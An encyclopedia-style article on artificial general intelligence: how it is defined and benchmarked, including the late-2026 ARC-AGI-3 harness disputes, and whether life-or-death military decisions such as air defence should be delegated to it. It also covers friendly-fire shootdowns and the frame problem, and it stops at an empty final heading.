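# Artificial general intelligence and its use for military and other high-consequence tasks

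## Narrow systems, general systems and the question of delegation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a possible future AI that would match people at almost all intellectual tasks, though researchers dispute where the threshold lies. Armed forces already use much automation, but they have been slower to let it make decisions in which a mistake could kill someone. A common explanation is that machines do not understand the situation they act in. AGI might remove that obstacle, but whether anyone should then delegate such decisions to it is a separate question, and people easily confuse the two.

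### Narrow AI, general-purpose models and agents

Narrow AI does one task, or a small family of tasks, and fails outside them. IBM's online introduction to AGI lists chess, medical diagnosis, forecasting and driving as typical examples. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, beat the world champion in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. If the organisers had changed how the bishop moves, engineers would have had to rebuild part of the machine, while a club player would have adjusted within a game or two.

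Narrow systems can fail in situations their designers did not anticipate. Designers decide in advance what information the system takes in (such as the position of pieces in a game, or the speed and heading of an object on radar), which answers it can give, and what counts as a good answer. Within those limits, it may be faster and more accurate than any expert. But it cannot take account of a fact the designers left out, however important that fact is. It still returns an answer, because it sorts the unusual case into whichever of its categories fits best, often with no sign that anything is unusual. Systems that learn from examples have a similar problem, because they pick up patterns that held in the examples but may not hold elsewhere.

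Air defence has produced deadly examples. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. Newsbomb's *Το «κακό συνήθειο» με τις καταρρίψεις από φίλια πυρά*, a Greek survey of friendly-fire shootdowns, quotes the Royal Air Force's explanation that the battery had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. On 3 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot. In both cases, other people in the coalition knew the decisive fact, that a friendly crew was in the air.

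Developers train a general-purpose model on broad data, and users apply it to many tasks, including ones the developers never had in mind. Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, takes in text and images and produces text. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives Anthropic's own scores for the model, which should not be read as independent results: 69.9% on a test of software engineering, 89.3% on a test of operating a computer and 74.2% on a very hard general examination. Deep Blue could not have attempted any of these tests because it could only play chess.

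Such a model becomes an agent when someone gives it tools and a goal and lets it take many steps without directing each one. Fable 5.2 works this way in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. When a user asks it to fix a bug, the agent reads the files, changes a few lines, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. The underlying model is the same, but its outputs now change things in the world before anyone has read them.

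### The reasoning in three steps

The usual line of thought about AGI and grave decisions runs as follows.

1. Today's automation lacks the grasp of context that grave decisions need.
2. AGI might have that grasp, and many scientists expect AGI within about two decades.
3. If AGI comes, using it for such decisions is a choice and does not follow from the technology.

Understanding context here means recognizing which facts bear on a decision, including facts nobody listed in advance, and acting on them. The best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel on watch in a bunker outside Moscow in September 1983. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, told the story in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The early-warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Petrov knew that the system's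 satellites were new, and he distrusted new equipment. He also thought that a country starting a nuclear war would launch far more than five missiles. He called the ground radar stations, which had detected nothing. Although he put the odds of a real attack at about even, he told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. Scharre says an automated system would have done whatever it was programmed to do.

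The story of Petrov supports the claim about automation better than it supports a general faith in people. It concerns one officer who guessed right at even odds, and it is famous because he did. At the start of March 2026, three American F-15E fighters came down over Kuwait, and observers at first suspected a ground-based air-defence system. According to Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, which relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources, a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot had shot down all three. All six airmen survived. Iranian drones had just killed six American soldiers nearby, and the sky was full of aircraft, missiles and drones. It would be fair to compare a machine with a frightened pilot on a day like that, at least as much as with Petrov.

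Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, pressed him on whether AGI would do better. She argued that a system with hard-coded rules might well fail where Petrov succeeded, but that a language model has a great deal of background knowledge and can reason about why an attack with five missiles would be strange. Scharre is more cautious. He notes that a commander can tell soldiers that they may defend themselves but must not start a war, and can trust them to work out what that means on the spot. He does not know whether AI systems will understand the consequences of their actions in the same way, though he allows that they may. Charles Simon, the head of a small AI company, was much more confident in a 2022 opinion piece for C4ISRNET, a defence publication. He expected AGI to have common sense and to generalise from "scanty or incomplete input", as people do, but offered no test that would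 show it.

This disagreement is partly about definitions. Levin and Maas, in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), use AGI for systems that are at least at human level in every cognitive domain. Such a system would by definition understand context, so the only doubt is whether and when anyone will build one. Under a looser definition, a system could count as AGI and still be poor at the judgement that grave decisions require. Levin and Maas wrote in 2020 that a large proportion of AI researchers expected human-level systems within four or five decades. Common estimates have since become much shorter.

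Many accounts of AGI skip the point that people choose whether to use it. Simon wrote that commanders "will" come to decide only in consultation with AGI, and that its control over society will grow because people listen to its advice and follow it. Every stage of that forecast is something people do. Scharre insists that militaries can choose how they adopt a technology, and air defence provides some evidence for his view. Countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s but have not widely used their automated modes in actual conflicts.

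That record is only partly encouraging. If crews left the automatic mode off because they distrusted it, they would no longer have that reason with a machine that understood context. Scharre also expects strong competitive pressure to remove people from some combat decisions, since a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. Delegation is therefore a choice, but states may have to make it quickly and under pressure.

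### Where the term comes from

The term "artificial general intelligence" has been linked to military concerns since it was first used. Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper he prepared for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. His main worry was molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build products from the molecular scale up, copy themselves, and could multiply a country's arsenal within days. He saw advanced AI as another way the same danger could arise.

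Gubrud defined advanced AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. They had to be able to replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

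Gubrud focused on replacing people because, he argued, they limit how much a country can produce and how hard it can fight. They get tired, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars". A fully automated war machine would go into action without delay or resistance, and rivals of roughly equal strength would each feel pressed to build up first. On this view, human reluctance restrains states from fighting, and a state that replaces its soldiers to eliminate their errors also loses that restraint. Gubrud did not think the outcome was fixed. He argued for arms control, mutual monitoring and eventually an integrated international security system, but admitted that these would take unprecedented cooperation and restraint.

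Few people noticed the phrase at the time, and others later came up with it independently. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad, human-level abilities and disliked their working title, "Real AI". He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". The book came out in 2005 according to Goertzel, or 2007 according to IBM. A few years later, someone pointed Goertzel to Gubrud's paper.

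Goertzel wanted to avoid "strong AI", the inventor Ray Kurzweil's name for much the same idea. Its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed rude to the people who had built Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for the thesis that any machine behaving as if it has a mind really has one. Kurzweil himself used "narrow AI" as the opposite, and that term remained in use. Goertzel admits that "artificial general intelligence" is an imperfect name, because no real intelligence is totally general and nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is. His usage also dropped Gubrud's reference to industry and war, so the term now describes breadth of ability without specifying its use.

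### High-consequence tasks

A high-consequence task is one in which a single wrong decision can cause death, irreversible harm or very large loss. Such tasks differ in how severe the worst outcome is, whether anyone can undo it, and how much time there is to correct a mistake before it takes effect. These factors can vary independently. A payment to the wrong account may be enormous but still recoverable. A wrong prescription can kill, but a pharmacist may have hours to catch it. A missile fired at a friendly aircraft is lethal and irreversible, and there are only moments to stop it.

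Institutions can sometimes pause automated systems to give people time to respond. Automated trading programs react to one another within milliseconds and have occasionally driven prices into sudden "flash crashes". Exchanges responded with circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too sharply. Scharre points out that war has nothing comparable, because neither side can call a pause in the fighting.

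A shortage of time can strengthen the practical case for delegating a decision to a machine, and it also makes the machine's errors harder to catch. The tasks with the strongest case for delegation are therefore often the ones where errors are hardest to catch. Navies automated air defence because a crew cannot deal one by one with several missiles arriving from different sides, but with only seconds to act, the crew also has almost no chance to take back a wrong shot.

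### Delegation and the loop

Delegation means letting a system's output take effect without a person first judging the individual case. Suppose a warship's radar detects an approaching object. If the ship's air and missile defence system tracks the object, classifies it as a threat and recommends firing, and an officer must approve the launch, there is a human in the loop. The officer may rely heavily on the system's classification, but must still judge that particular object before the ship fires.

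When the crew switches on the automated mode, the system detects and classifies targets and fires by itself, while the officer watches the display and can halt it. The crew has delegated the decision to fire, and the officer is "on the loop". If nobody is watching, or the attack unfolds too quickly for anyone to step in, people are "out of the loop". In the automated mode, the ship's defences fit the usual description of an autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated.

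Whether a human is on the loop or out of it depends more on the time available to intervene than on the formal rules. If an officer needs ten seconds to understand the display and the system fires after four, the officer supervises it in name only. Officials also use these terms loosely. Senior American officers often say they want humans in the loop, but according to Scharre, this is not US policy.

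A person still decides to turn on the automated mode. That decision covers a whole class of cases before anyone has seen any of them, so that person needs to know what is likely to be in the sky that day and how the system treats things it was never designed for. International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits whom the ship may attack in either mode.

Whether a ship shoots at the right target also depends on more than the human's role in the decision to fire. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter that was returning to its carrier, at a time when Houthi drones were attacking the carrier group. Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the Navy's investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind the error. A crew with poor training and unreliable equipment is a weak safeguard whatever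 its role in the decision.

### The strongest systems in late 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Evidence since then shows that models perform unevenly across different kinds of task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published new results on 20 November. According to Faisal, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the strongest models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did much worse on work that calls for judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them to be useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue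 on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that models manage far shorter tasks in real work than such tests suggest. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), finds that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants.

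## What counts as artificial general intelligence

Whether GPT-6 Astra began an "AGI era", as OpenAI announced, depends on the definition of AGI. Researchers have proposed many definitions, which differ in what they measure as well as in the level they require. Some are based on how many human jobs a system can do, others on how quickly it learns, and one well-known formula on its performance across every problem a computer could generate. A system could meet several of these definitions and still be unfit for a particular military or other high-consequence task.

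### Goals, jobs and learning

The most abstract definition comes from Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter describe intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn that phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

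Here π is the agent, which is any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. An environment μ is a world that returns an observation and a reward after each action. E contains every environment that a computer could run and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so the factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20. The sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

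Deep Blue would score a little for chess on this scale and almost nothing for other tasks. The formula ranks systems but sets no threshold for AGI. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a worse problem. Program length depends on the programming language, so a contrived choice of language can put a poor agent near the top of the scale.

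Nils Nilsson, an American pioneer of AI, proposed an "employment test" in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). To pass, programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the share of jobs they can do acceptably measures progress. Some of those jobs are physical, so a system that cannot do physical work would fall short. The jobs also include those of soldiers, radar operators and intelligence analysts. In principle, a collection of separate programs, one per job, could pass without any of them being general. Nilsson wanted developers to instead build systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, as people can.

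OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test because the machine must outperform people rather than merely do acceptable work, but looser because "most" allows exceptions. The charter doesn't specify whether to measure work by jobs, hours or wages. The exceptions could include military and other high-consequence tasks. Deciding whether to fire on an unidentified aircraft, for example, is a tiny part of any economy, so a system could meet the definition without making such decisions well.

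François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, objected to using skill as the measure of intelligence. He argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can produce skill at any chosen task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, and that this skill is little evidence of how a system will perform on tasks they did not foresee. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, allowing for its prior knowledge, its amount of practice and how unfamiliar the tasks are. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, the one that needed fewer rounds of practice is more intelligent.

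This definition comes closer than the economic ones to describing what went wrong with the Patriot batteries in 2003. It also sets no threshold for AGI, but Chollet wrote in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that people will know AGI is here when they can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

### Grades and test scores

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, replaces a single threshold with a grid of performance against generality. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Systems are either narrow or general, and a general one must handle a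 wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

Morris and colleagues classify Deep Blue as virtuoso narrow AI and the ChatGPT of 2023 as "emerging AGI". The second rating shows how little the term "AGI" can mean when no level is given. They thought that most earlier ideas of AGI corresponded to the competent level, which no public system had then reached. That level requires competence at most tasks, so a competent AGI could still be very poor at some. They rate systems on what they can do, whether or not anyone uses them, so by their definition AGI could exist for years while every armed force declined to use it.

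The grid came without tests for placing a model in one of its boxes. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to supply a set of tests in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. Their tests are based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing a century of human ability tests and which divides intelligence into broad abilities. *A Definition of AGI* uses ten of these abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and adapts human tests to measure each one. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

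| Domain (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising words to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, working out what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
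| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's most striking score is the zero for memory storage. It could recall a great deal from its training, but it could not remember something new a few days later unless other software recorded it and fed it back. A watch officer with the same limitation would be unfit for most duties, however knowledgeable.

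Hendrycks and colleagues also deliberately leave out physical skills and specialised professional know-how, and they do not present the score as a forecast of automation. A well-educated adult needs years of training to command a frigate or run an intensive care ward, so even a system that scored 100% would only be at the point where people begin training for such jobs.

Scores on human tests may also mean something different for a machine. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so an examiner can infer a lot from a few results. But GPT-5's scores range from zero to full marks, so a high mark in mathematics doesn't show that its memory or vision is good.

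### Whether strengths can offset weaknesses

A simple average counts a point the same in every domain. Suppose a system scores 70% in eight domains and zero in the other two. Its arithmetic mean is (8 × 70%) ÷ 10, or 56%, about the same as GPT-5's total. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a zero in any domain makes the whole result zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean flatters lopsided systems. Reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on storage, so he thinks a general system needs adequate ability everywhere. His alternative uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

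M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Each s is the score in one domain and n is the number of domains. With p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which depends most on the weakest scores. Fourati calculates the average for every p from −1 to 1 and then averages the results, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%.

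He could not use zeros, because the formula breaks down on them when p is negative, so he replaced each one with a floor of one millionth. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, where the strict answer is zero. With the published domain scores and a floor of one hundredth, the same procedure gives about 36%. The choice of floor matters far more than it should, because nobody can measure the difference between a memory score of one millionth and one of one hundredth.

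Fourati supports the 24% figure with outside evidence from ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark on which two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18%. Those scores are closer to 24% than to 58%, the simple mean he lists for GPT-5. This support is weak because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of an adult's mental range are different quantities, and two models are too few to show that they are correlated.

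The case for the simple mean is better than it first looks. No domain can score above 100%, so the average reaches 100% only when all ten do. Strength in one domain therefore can't qualify a system as AGI, though it can make the system look closer to qualifying. The simple mean also rises with progress in any domain, whereas a strict geometric mean would have stayed at zero between GPT-4 and GPT-5 despite large gains in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. The simple mean doesn't need a floor to handle scores of zero, and it is steadier. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from zero to 30%, the simple mean would rise by three points, while Fourati's version of the geometric mean would rise from 16% to more than 50%.

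The simple mean seems the more sensible choice for tracking research. It is a poor guide to delegation, though, because a person deciding whether to hand over a task needs to know how the system scores on the abilities the task requires. No single average provides that information, and neither does Fourati's lower figure.

### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

These arguments now apply to an actual system, GPT-6 Astra. The dispute centres on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's successor to its earlier puzzle tests and the closest thing to a practical trial of Chollet's definition. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes it as a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The system has to explore, infer the rules and the goal, and plan its moves. Ordinary people can solve the games, but the best models earlier in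 2026 could not. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

To play the games in ARC-AGI-3, a model needs a harness, the software that shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and determines what it retains from one move to the next. In July 2026 OpenAI complained that the official harness, with which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, discarded the model's reasoning after every action. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. Sol then finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public ranking had got past the first.

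The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that those settings raised Sol's overall score to 38.3%, above the 30.2% that Anthropic's Opus 5 had reached in the official harness. Chollet largely accepted the point. He ruled out harnesses built to beat the benchmark but allowed general-purpose settings that any customer can use, provided testers report the settings and the cost.

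Astra's results in September followed the same pattern on a larger scale. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, at a cost of about $26,000. The score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the adapter run cost less, at $18,817. The information Astra could keep between moves evidently mattered more than how long it reasoned about each one, since it still scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

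Both scores are genuine. The 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models under equal conditions, while the 99.9% is closer to what a customer using OpenAI's own tools might get on games of this kind. Many reports compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and TNW admits that its launch coverage did too. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still an eightfold rise within about two months.

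A newer claim makes ARC-AGI-3 scores harder to interpret. The team behind Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, says that its harness raised Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. The team was testing its own product, so the result deserves some caution. If it holds up, a model that most people rank below Astra can also clear the games with the right software around it, and a high score reflects the engineering at least as much as the model.

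OpenAI makes the strongest claim, with its president, Greg Brockman, calling its Astra model AGI. On its launch page, the company reports that Astra saturated ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of the levels. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize praised the model on the same page as "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance". However, ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports his foundation's view that the benchmark's games are a limited test in closed environments and that saturating them does not prove AGI has arrived.

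Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, co-wrote the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the system impressive and is pleased that it builds explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he has long championed, but he does not know how robust that ability is. He expected the system to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best in fields where someone can check the answer. METR's November findings on judgement fit his guess.

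The other definitions do little to settle the question. Legg and Hutter's score cannot be calculated, and Hendrycks and colleagues published results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI set the charter's standard for itself, and figures on paid work would be the natural evidence for meeting it. But according to an October article in EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks. Brockman may turn out to be right under some definition, but success at closed games does not show that he is right under OpenAI's.

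### Superintelligence, consciousness and autonomy

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. A system only as capable as an ordinary professional in all fields would be AGI on most definitions but far from superintelligent. Morris and colleagues place superintelligence at the top level of general AI in their grid, where the system outperforms everyone. Some researchers expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence by automating AI research, but no definition of AGI includes this prediction.

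None of the definitions above depends on whether a system is conscious, that is, whether it has experiences. They all concern what a system can do or learn. Gubrud's 1997 definition also leaves out consciousness. An AGI could run an air-defence network without being conscious, and proof that a machine was conscious would not show that it could tell a friendly aircraft from a missile.

Autonomy causes more practical confusion, partly because OpenAI's charter includes "highly autonomous" in its definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues separate autonomy from ability. They describe a range of roles people can give a system, from a tool a person fully controls, through consultant and collaborator, to an agent that acts alone. Greater ability makes more of these roles possible, but people still choose among them.

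Treating ability and autonomy separately is more useful for weapons. A warship's automated defences are autonomous weapons, but they are narrow AI. An AGI that only drafted advice for a staff officer would have far more ability and far less autonomy. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore not cover most uses of AGI, and a rule that applied only to AGI would not cover the warship's defences.

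### AGI and "Super Intelligence" in American law

Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* in the U.S. Senate on 31 July 2025 to create a Pentagon steering committee on AGI. As introduced, the bill defines AGI as AI systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems for specific tasks in defined domains. Congress later provided for a steering committee in section 1535 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026.

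The definition resembles the one by Hendrycks and colleagues but omits the measurements. It doesn't specify which humans to compare systems with, and "most cognitive tasks" is as open to interpretation as OpenAI's "most economically valuable work". The word "potential" makes the definition even looser. One official could argue that Astra already has the potential to match people at most cognitive tasks, another could deny it, and both readings would be fair. This ambiguity does little harm when setting up a committee to study the subject, but it would matter much more if the same definition determined which systems were illegal.

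Another pair of bills would do something similar for superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 and which has not become law. It would ban AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or that can destroy or disempower humanity. The first test overlaps heavily with Rounds's definition, so a system that clearly exceeded people at most cognitive tasks would count as AGI under his bill and be banned as superintelligence under Sanders's. The second test is based on danger rather than intelligence, so it could cover a system that most researchers would not call superintelligent.

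President Trump then gave the word a third meaning. On 29 September 2026 he signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It tells federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports Trump's complaint that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", and a White House fact sheet that presents the new name as a more accurate description of what current systems can do. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* also links the change to growing public hostility toward AI, citing a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on it.

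The newspaper also prints the full order, which confirms that only the term has changed. Section 3 gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* paraphrases that definition as covering any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. Deep Blue would meet this definition. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, points out that the administration has taken over an existing term of art. The term had referred to machines that outclass all of humanity, and federal documents now also apply it to software that sorts mail.

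Following the order, the Marine Corps told its personnel on 23 October to adopt the new term, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Its guidance leaves the rules on security, acquisition and responsible use unchanged. On 13 November the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes its head, Cameron Stanley, as saying that the department has "moved beyond experimental prototypes". The announcement also says that existing programmes and contracts will continue without interruption, so the new name is no evidence that the office has acquired AGI or superintelligence. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts call the term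 more aspirational than accurate.

The statutory definition may not last. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to send him proposed legislative language for a federal definition of Super Intelligence that reflects the capabilities the order praises, and to assess whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. No proposal appears to have become public by the deadline of 28 November 2026, although one may exist, since the order only requires the adviser to submit it to the president. Meanwhile, The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports Trump's claim that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, will soon make the term mandatory for private companies. Neither the commission nor the White House immediately explained how, and a binding rule could face a challenge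 on free-speech grounds.

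## What it would mean for a machine to understand context

Understanding context means picking out the facts that bear on a decision and acting on them. A tester can check for this ability by changing one fact in a situation and seeing whether the system's decision changes when the fact ought to matter and stays the same when it ought not to. A system understands context to the extent that it passes both checks in situations nobody prepared it for.

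In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre gave the example of a drone whose camera picks out someone in a dark alley. Telling whether the person is holding a rifle or a rake is object recognition, and with enough images AI could probably become better at it than people. Deciding whether the person is an enemy fighter is much harder, because civilians in the area may carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits, and a man with a shovel may have just buried a bomb.

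Understanding context takes more than having data. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell if a user who wants to wash a car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The user should drive, because the car has to be there. Without further help, the model answered incorrectly in all 20 trials. Adding facts about the car, its location and where it was parked raised its success rate to 30%. Making the model spell out the situation and the task before answering, without those extra facts, raised it to 85%.

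A longer input doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the technique that worked best for Jo produced correct answers 100% of the time in a ten-line prompt but between 0 and 30% of the time in a sixty-line one. Both studies tested only one question, so their percentages don't carry over to other tasks.

As with AGI, consciousness is a separate matter, since a machine could pass both checks without experiencing anything.

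### The frame problem

Researchers had run into this difficulty by 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two pioneers of logic-based AI, described the frame problem. They wanted a program to work out the results of actions by logical proof. In one example, a person looks up a number in the telephone book, dials it and starts a conversation. McCarthy and Hayes could not prove that this would work until they added a rule that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

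Every action needs many rules of this kind because it leaves almost everything unchanged. With n actions and m facts that can change, a programmer might have to write n × m rules, so 100 actions and 1,000 facts could require 100,000 rules. *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) defines the frame problem as how to avoid having to state everything an action does not change.

An obvious shortcut is to assume that an action changes only what its rules mention. *Cognitive Wheels*, a 1984 paper by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, illustrates how this can fail with a story about a robot called R1, which has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has that fact stored, but its plan doesn't take into account that moving the wagon will also move the bomb.

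The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which works out the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. Their third robot, R2D1, sorts consequences by relevance and ignores the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of items to its list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

R2D1 fails because it has to examine each irrelevant fact before it can ignore it. Dennett illustrates this problem with a walking encyclopedia, which would walk over a cliff despite all its information about cliffs and gravity unless it could find the right piece of knowledge in time. He also grants that intelligent people overlook obvious flaws in their plans, so a machine need not be perfect to meet the standard.

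A related difficulty is knowing what must be true for an action to work. Dialling a number leads to a conversation unless the line is dead, the directory has a misprint or the other person has fallen ill, and anyone can think of another exception. Dennett borrows a puzzle from McCarthy about crossing a river in a rowing boat. One solver proposes using a bridge, since nobody said there wasn't one, and then objects to the official answer because the boat might leak. People deal with such cases by assuming that other things are equal, which is useful because they don't have to list those things.

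Listing the relevant facts beforehand fails because the list has no natural end, searching it takes too long, and what belongs on it depends on a situation that has not happened yet. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025), Murray Shanahan later used mathematical logic to describe unchanging facts efficiently. His approach helps with the narrow problem McCarthy and Hayes described. The broad problem is how a system can be sensitive to "context-dependent relevance", as Wheeler puts it in *Cognition in Context* (2008).

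### How trained models get round the list

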